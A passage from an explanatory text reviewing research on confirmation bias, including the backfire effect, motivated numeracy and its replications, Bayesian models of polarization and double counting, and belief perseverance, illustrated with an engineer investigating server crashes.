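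Some individuals may still become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that researchers had been counting two different changes as polarization. Some people moved from a moderate view to an extreme one, while others moved from neutral to moderate. Kuhn and Lao thought that only the first change was polarization, and found that it happened after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

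Guess and Coppock could not rule out that a few people moved away from the evidence, because an average can hide them. But if the evidence had moved people in opposite directions, their answers should have become more spread out, and in the death-penalty experiment they found no reliable sign of this. They also looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, and at people with extreme and moderate views, and found no group that moved away from the evidence.

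Their two other experiments gave broadly similar results. In one, 1,170 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Among people who already wanted a high minimum wage, watching two videos in favour of raising it increased the amount they wanted by about $1.40 an hour, compared with watching one video on each side, and watching two videos against lowered it by about $1.70. Among opponents, the changes were in the same directions but smaller, at about 60 and 70 cents. In the other experiment, 2,122 Americans were given invented findings about gun laws shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. The findings barely affected their views on most questions, perhaps because the country was already arguing heatedly about guns. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates that Guess and Coppock highlighted were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically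 significant.

Experiments have continued to support biased assimilation, the tendency to judge studies more harshly when their results are unwelcome. But people can still learn something from studies they judge harshly, and the claim that evidence usually pushes opposing views further apart has not held up. Whether it is unreasonable to trust a study less because of its result is a separate question, discussed with the formal models.

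### Corrections that backfire

A related claim, known as the backfire, boomerang or backlash effect, is that telling people they are wrong makes them believe the error more strongly. This goes further than polarization, because the evidence points only one way and people are said to move the other way. As early as 1944, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues remarked on people who resented what they had read or heard and moved away from it.

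The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, became much better known after the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in 2010. They had people read mock news articles containing false claims, and some people also read a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there.

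Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized issues on which a backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that reliably produced one. Guess and Coppock describe 36 tests from this work and mention a backfire in one. A single backfire in that many tests could easily arise by chance.

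In one experiment, large amounts of unwelcome information persuaded people. Based on this experiment, some people have proposed that small amounts backfire, but Guess and Coppock point out that the effects of small amounts were too small to distinguish from zero.

A few studies have found that attempts to persuade people can backfire. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues corrected a false belief about vaccines, and people who were already wary of vaccination became less willing to be vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect in 2015. Another researcher found that some ways of presenting climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans. People may also give false answers to political questions to show support for their party, which makes it hard to tell what they believe. The evidence suggests that backfires can happen but are unusual, so the risk of strengthening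 a colleague's explanation is a poor reason to withhold good evidence against it.

### A table that misleads people who read it quickly

In the experiments so far, people judged studies whose quality had no definite right answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a problem that had one. They told some volunteers that researchers had tested a new skin cream on patients with a rash, and showed them how many got better and how many got worse. The volunteers had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. They did not see the last column of the table.

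| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

People tend to take one of two shortcuts with such tables. They may see that 223 patients got better with the cream and only 75 got worse, and conclude that it works. But most patients got better without it too. Or they may compare the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream. But 298 patients used the cream and only 128 did not, so more would have got better with it even if it did nothing.

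The right comparison is between the share of patients who got better with the cream, 223 out of 298 (75%), and the share who got better without it, 107 out of 128 (84%). Patients who used the cream were therefore about nine percentage points less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose these numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In another version they swapped the headings, so that 223 patients got worse with the cream and 75 got better. Someone using either shortcut would then conclude that the cream is harmful, although 25% of patients who used it got better, compared with 16% of those who didn't.

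Engineers can make the same mistake. Suppose 223 servers with a new driver crashed and 75 did not, while 107 servers with the old driver crashed and 21 did not. Someone who suspects the new driver will notice that more than twice as many servers crashed with it as with the old one. But the crash rate was lower with the new driver. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that people find the correct comparison hard because it requires relating two fractions, which takes more time and effort than comparing whole numbers.

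### Does being good with numbers make bias worse?

Kahan and colleagues gave other volunteers the same numbers with different headings. The numbers were now counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, grouped by whether the city had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version the numbers, correctly read, showed that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban than in cities without one, and in the other that it was more likely to rise. Each of the 1,111 American adults in the study saw one of the four versions. They also took a nine-question test of *numeracy*, meaning both skill with numbers and a willingness to think carefully about them.

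The experiment was meant to decide between two explanations of why people disagree about facts that science can investigate. One is that most people don't understand scientific evidence very well. If so, people who are better with numbers should agree more, because they can interpret the evidence correctly. The other, which Kahan and colleagues favoured, is that people protect their standing in groups they belong to. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but a person who holds an opinion their friends reject could lose those friends' trust. People who are good with numbers have just as much reason to agree with their friends, and are better able to find support for what their friends believe. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected disagreement to be greater among them. The proposal that people use skill with numbers selectively, to protect their group's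 views, is known as *motivated numeracy*.

Overall, 59% of people got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream versions, people with higher numeracy did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75% of those who answered at least seven questions on the numeracy test correctly got the right answer.

In the gun-control versions, both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did better when the right answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the size of this effect. They estimated that people who got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it went against it. For people who got seven right, the estimated gap was 45 points.

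The gap was larger because numerate people did better mainly when the right answer fit their political views. When the data showed that the ban reduced crime, a highly numerate liberal was 32 percentage points more likely to get the right answer than a less numerate one. When the data showed that the ban increased crime, the advantage was only about 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern, with an advantage of 21 points when the data showed an increase in crime and 3 points when they showed a decrease.

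Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people accept a shortcut's answer without checking further if they like it. If they don't, they check the numbers more carefully and discover the mistake. Less numerate people might also want to look further after an unwelcome answer, but are less likely to find the right calculation. The same thing could happen in a crash investigation if an engineer checks the totals only when the raw counts seem to show that their own component was at fault.

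One result did not fit an explanation based on political loyalty. People of average numeracy and average political views were 26 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people on both sides expected the ban not to work. If so, some of the errors in this experiment came from people's expectations and not from a wish to defend a group.

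The main finding was also rather uncertain. The estimate that the gap was 20 points larger among numerate people had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Kahan and colleagues also did not expect the effect to appear on most technical questions. They argued that very few facts become signs of group loyalty, and gave the usefulness of antibiotics against bacteria as an example of one that hasn't. Their theory would apply to a crash investigation only if blaming a particular component had become a sign of group loyalty.

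### Attempts to repeat the finding

Kahan and Peters repeated their experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, counted this among four successful replications. Another of the four, by Nurse and Grant, tested 504 Australians on climate change instead of gun control.

But other teams found the political bias without the extra bias among numerate people. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave 76 students at Brown University problems on political subjects, such as police training, and neutral ones, such as fertiliser. The students did better when the data agreed with their mostly liberal views. More numerate students did better overall but showed no sign of a larger bias. The main analysis covered only 55 students, and Ballarini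 and Sloman acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect such an effect.

Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, most of them British, on whether a stricter border policy made immigrants more or less radical. Again, people did better when the right answer suited their political outlook, and again the bias was no larger among those with higher numeracy. The researchers had planned to test 1,600 people but could not afford to. They calculated the smallest effect they could have detected, but could not tell whether the original effect was that large, because nobody had reported its size in a comparable form. The average score on their numeracy test was 5.4 out of 7, so the test may also have been too easy to pick out the most skilled people.

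Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they hoped for. Some later researchers call the outcome a failure to replicate, while others call it mixed.

Political bias does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) tested 1,114 people with tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans, although these topics were politically contentious in the United States. On some topics, people did much better when the numbers supported one conclusion than when they supported the opposite one. As with the gun ban, this may reflect what people on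 both sides expected.

Kahan and Peters responded to the failures by arguing that a fair test needed a large, representative sample. A small study can easily miss a real effect, especially when the effect is a difference between two differences, as it is here. Volunteers recruited through universities or websites may also differ from typical Americans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand set out to meet these objections in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They tested 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the US population, more than twice as many as in the original study. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They preregistered the study and used the numbers from the original study in their tables. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police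 accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their political side. But higher numeracy improved people's answers by almost exactly the same amount whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome. The estimated difference had a narrow margin of error, so this is much stronger evidence against the original claim, that numeracy helps more when the right answer is welcome, than a small study that failed to find an effect.

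For gun control taken by itself, the pattern was the reverse of the one in the original study. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more likely to find the right answer if it favoured their side, while the gap was 2 points among people with above-average numeracy. This contrast could be due to chance. Only about a fifth of the volunteers saw the gun-control table, somewhat fewer people than in the original study, so the evidence on that subject is less decisive than the overall result. Taxation was the only subject that showed a pattern like the original one, and that difference was not statistically significant either.

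Stagnaro and colleagues also tried to separate political loyalty from expectation. Before showing the table, they asked people for their position on the subject, and in their analysis they accounted for what people already believed about the policy's effects. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their earlier belief, and about 8 points more likely when it matched their political side. Both seem to matter, but researchers can't measure beliefs perfectly, so some of what looks like loyalty may still be expectation.

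Stagnaro and colleagues reviewed earlier work and listed one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. Their list only partly overlaps with Connor and colleagues' list, which includes two other American successes. The two teams would agree that people often misread numbers in favour of their own side. But the best available test suggests that people who are good with numbers are less likely to misread them, even when the right answer is unwelcome. Being good at statistics is not, by itself, a reason to distrust someone's analysis of a contested question.

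### Asking people to compare readings of the data

If numerate people go wrong because they stop at a shortcut that gives the answer they want, showing them other ways to read the table might help. Ballarini and Sloman tried this with about half of their students. For a problem with a table or bar chart, these students saw three interpretations of the numbers, two based on the shortcuts and one on the correct comparison of ratios. They had to choose the one that best explained the data, or write their own, before answering the problem.

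Among the more numerate students, 68% of answers were correct with the interpretations and 43% without them. Their political bias also almost disappeared with the interpretations. They did better when the right answer agreed with their views than when it contradicted them, by 25 percentage points without the interpretations but only 3 with them. They seem to have been able to recognise the right method when they saw it, even though they had not always looked for it.

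The less numerate students did worse with the interpretations, getting 13% right instead of 28%. Their measured bias fell from 26 points to 11, but this was hardly an improvement, because when nearly everyone is wrong, there is little room for accuracy to differ between welcome and unwelcome answers.

These results come from a very small study and are hard to interpret. The students took the numeracy test after the problems, so seeing the interpretations may have affected their scores and therefore which group they were put in. About a third of the numerate students who saw the interpretations also suspected that the study was testing them for something, and some guessed bias. Ballarini and Sloman replied that students could not have worked out the right answer from suspicion alone. That is true, but suspicion might have made them try harder than they would in ordinary work.

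Encouraging people to read about both sides of a subject may not have the same effect. Connor and colleagues asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching medical treatments or immigration policy before seeing the table. Half used any sources they liked, and half used a website called rbutr, which pairs articles with rebuttals. The two groups did equally well, and the overall share of correct answers was 43%, close to the 41% in the original study. Some people had trouble with the website, and everyone did some research, so the experiment can't show whether the research helped at all. But general reading about immigration would not have told anyone to divide 223 by 298, whereas Ballarini and Sloman's students had the competing calculations in front of them while they looked at the numbers.

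## Formal models of when favouring the expected answer is an error

### Distrusting an unwelcome report

Readers may have good reason to think less of a study because its result surprises them, since a surprising result is some evidence that the source made a mistake. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less to trust the source and how far the result should still change their minds.

Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the new driver is causing the crashes, and runs a diagnostic tool. There is a 50% chance that the tool works perfectly. Otherwise it is broken, and its answers are no better than coin flips. The tool reports that the driver is not to blame. In 1,000 situations like this, the tool would clear the driver 300 times:

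| | Tool works | Tool is broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is to blame (900 cases) | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Driver is not to blame (100 cases) | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The tool works in only 50 of those 300 cases, so the engineer's trust in it should fall from 50% to about 17%. The driver is the cause in 225 of the 300, so the engineer's confidence in that explanation should fall from 90% to 75%.

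If the tool had reported the driver as the cause instead, the engineer's trust in the tool should have risen to 64%, and belief that the driver was the cause to 96%. A rational engineer therefore trusts the same tool more when it gives the expected answer. This fits psychologists' definition of biased assimilation, but the engineer has made no mistake, and the engineer's belief still moves towards the tool's report whichever answer it gives.

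### Counting the same report twice

The engineer makes a mistake if they use the lowered trust to discount the same report again. A tool with a 17% chance of working would clear the driver in 42% of cases where the driver is to blame and 58% of cases where it isn't, so the engineer's belief that the driver is to blame would fall only from 90% to 87%. But the 17% already reflects the report and the engineer's suspicion. The engineer should judge this report using the 50% from before it arrived, and use the 17% the next time the tool reports on something else.

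This error makes first impressions last. Suppose someone with no opinion hears from two such tools, and the first blames the driver while the second clears it. The reports are equally strong, so belief should return to 50%. A person who double counts goes to 75% after the first report, then finds the second suspicious, lowers trust in that tool to one third, and ends at 60%. With the reports in the opposite order, the same person would end at 40%. Double counting can also move people's beliefs further apart. After two conflicting reports, someone who began at 90% ends at about 97%, and someone who began at 10% ends at about 3%.

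Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They use it to explain why people who disagree about climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible.

Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) describes a similar mistake in teachers. A teacher can reasonably interpret a pupil's unclear answer in the light of the pupil's earlier work, but may then treat the resulting grade as fresh evidence of the pupil's ability. The paper also retells a story from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1919 described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold, implying that Adler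 would count his interpretation of this case as further evidence for the theory.

Double counting may sometimes be a tolerable shortcut. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) modelled people who first interpret each ambiguous signal and then update on the interpretation. They show confirmation bias and can polarize, but their method is nearly optimal if they have to interpret ambiguous signals and care much more about the near future than the distant one. That might justify the shortcut for an engineer who has to restore a service tonight, but less so for someone writing the report on what went wrong.

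### How a wrong belief can sustain itself

Rabin and Schrag model a person who sometimes misreads evidence against the hypothesis they favour. The person starts out undecided between two hypotheses and receives a long series of signals. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ, which is more than one half. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they have a probability *q* of misreading each signal for the other as support for the one they favour. They read agreeing signals correctly, apply Bayes' rule to what they think they saw, and don't know that they misread some signals.

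Now suppose the person leans the wrong way. A signal seems to agree with them if it really does, which has probability 1 − θ, or if it points to the truth and they misread it, which has probability *q*θ. The wrong belief tends to grow stronger when such signals make up more than half of the total:

$$(1-\theta) + q\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

If signals are right 60% of the time, a person who misreads more than one in six of the signals that contradict their belief may never discover that it is wrong, however much evidence arrives. Someone who misreads fewer than that always finds the truth eventually.

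The table gives the chance that someone who starts undecided ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis after an unlimited number of signals.

| | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.67 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for *q* | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Misreads 25% of contrary signals | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Misreads 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| Misreads 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

The chance of recovering from a wrong belief shrinks quickly as the belief gets stronger. If θ is 0.6 and the person misreads half of the contrary signals, 70% of signals seem to support that belief. Someone who has counted one more signal for it than against it has a 43% chance of ever getting back to an even count. With a lead of five signals, the chance is about 1%.

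Errors persist more easily when evidence is weak. When signals are right 90% of the time, a person has to misread 44% of contrary signals before an error can persist indefinitely, but when signals are barely better than chance, almost any misreading is enough. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, signals are right 55% of the time and the person starts out 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis. If the person misreads a third of contrary signals, there is nearly an 80% chance that they will never give it up. An engineer with a wrong theory will not necessarily correct it by collecting more noisy logs, and may do better with a single test that gives a clear answer.

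Rabin and Schrag expected similar results if people overlooked contrary signals instead of misreading them. By the same reasoning, the threshold would then be twice as high, or one in three when θ is 0.6, because overlooking a signal, unlike misreading it, adds no support for the error.

The model also implies that an outsider who knows about the bias, but sees only how many signals the person has counted on each side, should be less confident than that person is. The outsider should usually still favour the same hypothesis, since the person's choice is right more often than not. This may not hold when the bias is severe and the person reports mixed evidence, because the contrary signals they counted were all real, while many of the supporting ones may have been misread. People who have only recently changed their minds tend to be *underconfident*, because they were misreading evidence for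 their new view until they adopted it.

Rabin and Schrag assumed that people misread evidence and did not measure how often. They also assumed that this rate, *q*, stays the same however confident a person becomes, although they thought it would probably rise. The experiments in which people on both sides moved towards the evidence don't rule out self-sustaining errors. In this model, people move towards a contrary signal on average as long as they misread fewer than half of such signals, but when θ is 0.6, an error can sustain itself if they misread one in six.

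### When the same evidence should push people apart

If two people agree on how likely a piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule must move them in the same direction. For this reason, many psychologists long treated polarization, in which the same evidence moves people in opposite directions, as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that it can be rational when something besides the hypothesis affects the evidence. For example, two people look at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

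Jern and colleagues applied this idea to the death-penalty experiment. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She assumes that studies are 90% accurate when the experts are right, and no better than coin flips when they are wrong, because researchers' own views then distort the results. Conflicting studies are more common if the experts are wrong, so seeing one study on each side makes Alice more confident that they are wrong. Since she expects the experts to doubt deterrence, her belief in it rises from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the opposite views, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%.

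This explanation depends heavily on how likely Alice thinks it is that the experts agree with her. If she puts the chance at 80%, the same calculation lowers her belief to 69%. Lord and colleagues chose students who thought most of the research supported their own side, so the explanation fits them badly.

A second version from Jern and colleagues avoids the problem. Alice thinks the death penalty probably has a very strong deterrent effect, and reads one study that finds a very strong effect and one that finds a very weak effect. Together, the studies make a middling effect less likely. Since she had considered a very strong effect six times as likely as a very weak one, her belief that the death penalty deters murder rises to 85%. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the experiment could not rule out either kind of reasoning by the students.

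They also responded to the objection that Alice is double counting, the error described above, when she uses her belief to discount a study and ends up holding that belief more strongly. She does this in one calculation and leaves some probability that the unwelcome study is right. If she threw that study out altogether and then counted only the other one, she would become overconfident.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by giving 417 volunteers a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and volunteers saw how common each disease was. Two test results then pointed to diseases in different classes. In one version, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest. The results could not both be right, and the most common disease was much more likely, so volunteers should have become surer of the class they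 already favoured. When the experimenters made them choose which result to believe, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a version where the results pointed only to classes. When volunteers did not have to choose, the most common response was to become less sure.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the puzzle with 314 people. Again, more people became surer when they should have, 45% compared with 31%. But average confidence rose barely more than in the comparison group, whereas an ideal reasoner's would have risen from 65% to 83%. A model in which people consider only two possibilities at a time fitted the answers best. So people can polarize for good reasons, but in this puzzle they polarized less than they should have.

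In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that people can often *predict* how opinions will shift, and that accounts like Jern and colleagues' leave out this hardest part of the problem. Under Bayes' rule, a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Before running the diagnostic tool, the engineer should expect a 70% chance of ending at 96% and a 30% chance of ending at 75%, which averages 90%. An engineer who double counts would average 94%, and so could predict becoming surer before seeing any report. Jern and colleagues' Alice may move away from Bob after reading particular studies, but she can't expect in advance to become surer.

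Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* uses ideological sorting, in which people end up in like-minded groups, as its example of predictable changes in belief. Dorst thinks such changes can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it. For example, someone who looks for a flaw in an argument and finds one knows what to conclude, but someone who finds none may wonder whether they missed one. Each search can make a person's beliefs more accurate on average, even though a long series of searches shifts those beliefs in a predictable direction.

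The argument requires giving up the standard Bayesian assumption that a rational person knows what their evidence supports. It also faces the practical objection that people who can foresee which way their beliefs will drift can correct for it. If they don't, it is hard to see why others should trust their conclusions.

### Defending one-sided scrutiny, argument and search

Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Suppose the engineer reads a report that clears the driver. A dogmatic engineer rejects the report because they already believe the driver is to blame. Another engineer is equally suspicious of the report, but reads it carefully and finds that the test ran on the wrong machines. Suspicion prompted the careful reading, but the second engineer rejects the report because of the flaw, which would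 be just as good a reason for someone who had hoped the report was right.

Kelly applies the same argument to explanations. People look harder for other explanations of a fact when it seems to support something they don't believe. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which other explanations a person knows about, so two people with the same data can reasonably reach different conclusions if one has thought of more explanations.

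He does object to simply giving unwelcome studies less weight, because a person's conclusion would then depend on which study they read first. This is a good objection to double counting, but it doesn't apply to the full Bayesian calculation, in which a second report also changes how much to trust the source of the first, and two equally strong conflicting reports cancel out in either order.

Kelly accepts a large exception to his defence. People who check only one side's evidence find flaws only on that side, and if they know they do this, they should be less confident in the beliefs that benefited. He thinks people who are unaware of it can still be reasonable. That may be fair to them, but being unaware doesn't make their beliefs more likely to be true. An engineer who has found three flaws in the reports that clear the driver still doesn't know how many flaws there are in the reports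 that blame it.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend the bias differently in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, not for thinking alone. Someone trying to persuade a group needs reasons for their own side and can leave the objections to others. On this view, people produce one-sided arguments but judge other people's arguments fairly well, so a group that disagrees can divide the work and reach a better answer than its members would alone. In studies of Wason's card puzzle, groups that discussed it solved it far more often than individuals did.

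This defence assumes that somebody in the group disagrees, and that the members want the right answer and can recognise it. The card puzzle suits the defence well because its answer is easy to demonstrate. Many technical disputes have no such answer. If everyone on a team suspects the driver, discussion may only supply more reasons to blame it. The evolutionary claim is also hard to test, and even if it is true, it doesn't make the bias less harmful to an engineer working alone.

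Brody and colleagues' defence concerns only the choice of sources. In their model, a person wants to minimise the chance of picking the wrong one of two hypotheses, and chooses from a continuous range of sources that each answer yes or no. The best source is neutral when the person is 50% confident in each hypothesis, and moves closer to one hypothesis as confidence in it rises.

A friendly source is useful in this model because the closer a source is to a hypothesis, the more reliably it says yes when that hypothesis is true. In the paper's main example, the source closest to the favoured hypothesis would always say yes if the hypothesis were true, and about 85% of the time if it were false. A single no from this source would therefore refute the hypothesis, though a yes means little. Consulting a friendly source works only for people who take the no seriously, so the strategy doesn't excuse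 those who misread or dismiss contrary evidence.

Brody and colleagues show that a person who chooses sources optimally needs to remember only the latest answer, and that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of answers. They compare this person with someone who keeps consulting one weak source, which answers yes 58% of the time under one hypothesis and 47% under the other. Repeated independent answers from a single honest source also reduce error exponentially, but more slowly if the source is weak. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having better sources to choose from, rather than from leaning towards the favoured view.

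The model also relies on quantum probability, in which the order of two observations can change the conclusion and the observations need not have a joint probability distribution. Brody and colleagues argue that human judgement often works this way. Crash logs ordinarily do have a joint distribution, so it isn't clear that the result applies to them. The model also assumes that no source is trying to deceive, and Brody and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can be harmful when some sources are.

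### Separating what people want from what they expect

The engineer with the diagnostic tool did not want to blame the driver, but trusted the tool much less after it cleared the driver. An observer could easily have mistaken this for motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that most experiments on political bias are open to the same mistake. Researchers can randomly choose which result a person reads, but not whether that person is a Democrat or a Republican, and the two groups differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true.

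Statistically controlling for prior beliefs, as Stagnaro and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem. Other researchers have tried to design studies that vary either expectations or motives.

Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Darley and Gross that varied only expectations. Seventy students estimated the reading level of a nine-year-old girl after learning that she came from a well-off family or a poor one. Without further evidence, the two groups' estimates differed by about 0.4 of a school year. Other students also watched the same video of the girl answering questions with mixed success, and the gap between their two groups was almost a full year. Because the students' expectations were assigned at random, lasting differences in how two kinds of people read evidence can't explain this result, though they could explain the result of the death-penalty experiment. The students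 also had no obvious stake in the girl's reading level.

Gelpí and colleagues varied the motive instead. They gave 1,206 people puzzles like the medical one, about problems in their home state such as acid lakes. Half were told that one of the possible causes would mean a 5% rise in their own taxes. This group thought the problem was more likely to affect them personally, but the tax made no significant difference to how they updated on the test results. But a tax rise in a story is a fairly weak motive, and people may defend a real interest or a long-held loyalty much harder.

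In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler found a way to keep expectations from affecting trust. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and immigration, and had them give the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their number. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and people judged which had sent it.

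Suppose the message says "higher". An honest source sends it if the answer is above the person's number, and a lying source sends it if the answer is below. The person has just said that these are equally likely, so the message is no evidence of whether the source is honest, and trust should stay at 50% whatever the person believed about the answer beforehand. Trust fell in the diagnostic tool example because the engineer was 90% sure of one answer, whereas Thaler's question is set up so that everyone gives each answer a 50% chance.

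People nevertheless trusted messages more when they suited their political side. This is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference in how two parties rate a study, but it depends on people reporting their true midpoint. Someone who expects a higher number than they report has reason to trust a "higher" message even without motivated reasoning. If Democrats and Republicans both report more moderate numbers than they believe, and so misreport in opposite directions, their expectations could still explain some of the gap.

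## Experiments on why explanations persuade even when they are wrong

### Explaining a claim makes people believe it more

People become surer of a claim when they merely explain how it could be true, even though, according to Bayes' rule, they should change their minds in response to new evidence.

Handley-Miner and Young (2024), in *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?*, ran three studies with 476 people. In all three, people thought a claim more likely to be true after trying to explain it than after doing other tasks with it. In the first study, people read 30 headlines about scientific findings. For each one, they explained the finding, wrote down any thoughts they had, or retyped the headline word for word, then rated how likely it was to be true. In the second, people had also rated the headlines a week earlier, and in the third, some people simply read them. Retyping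 a headline requires reading every word, and writing down thoughts requires thinking about it, so the difference probably comes from explaining itself.

Some of this increase may be reasonable, because someone who thinks of a way the finding could have come about has learned that it isn't absurd. But people can often explain a finding and its opposite equally well, and in those cases being able to explain the finding is very weak evidence for it.

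*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident of a possibility after explaining or imagining it. Koehler proposes that to explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it would account for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they judge evidence and what information they look for, so they become more confident of the claim at the expense of other possibilities that are still viable. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they neither wanted it to be true nor suspected it beforehand.

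Suppose a manager asks the engineer with the failing servers how the new driver could cause a crash. The engineer works out that the driver might overwrite memory another program is using, and remembers that several of the crashed servers were short of memory. The engineer now has reason to think such crashes would be likely if the driver were at fault, but still doesn't know how likely they would be if it were not. The likelihood ratio depends on both probabilities, as in the problem with diseases A and B.

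An explanation from someone else has a similar effect. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, asked 130 people how confident they were in five claims about history, health and social policy. Half of them also read an explanation of each claim. For the claim that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines, the explanation added that people avoided the infected and stayed at home, and that the rich fled to the country. This describes what people did, but gives no evidence that it ended the plague. Average confidence in the five claims was 59 out of 100 without explanations and 70 with them.

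Tešić and Hahn then presented the claims as conversations to 52 other people. The explanations again raised confidence, from 51 to 62, and they also raised ratings of the speaker's reliability, from 45 to 58. The reliability ratings statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. This doesn't prove that trust in the speaker caused the extra confidence, because people may trust a speaker more when they already believe the claim. But when the researchers varied how reliable the speaker was, an explanation made more difference from an unreliable speaker than from a reliable one. It is sensible to take details as a sign that a speaker knows the subject, but people who are wrong can often supply them too.

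### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists call it *belief perseverance* when someone keeps a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. This is easier to recognise as an error than most of the behaviour described so far, because if all the evidence that changed someone's mind turns out to be invented, their belief should normally go back to what it was.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 204 female high-school students and undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers gave them false scores. The researchers later told them that the scores had been assigned at random in advance. Students given high scores still thought more highly of their own ability at the task than students given low scores did.

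These students had formed beliefs about themselves, and they might have had special reasons to keep them. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a subject that few students care about, whether people who like taking risks make good firefighters. In their main experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one, and saw each man's answers to questions about risky choices. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he was cautious.

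A third of the students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success, and learned afterwards that the researchers had made up both cases. Another third learned this without writing an explanation. The rest neither wrote an explanation nor learned that the cases were made up. Finally, all the students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. The table shows how many percentage points more often they expected good firefighters to take the risk than bad ones.

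| | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

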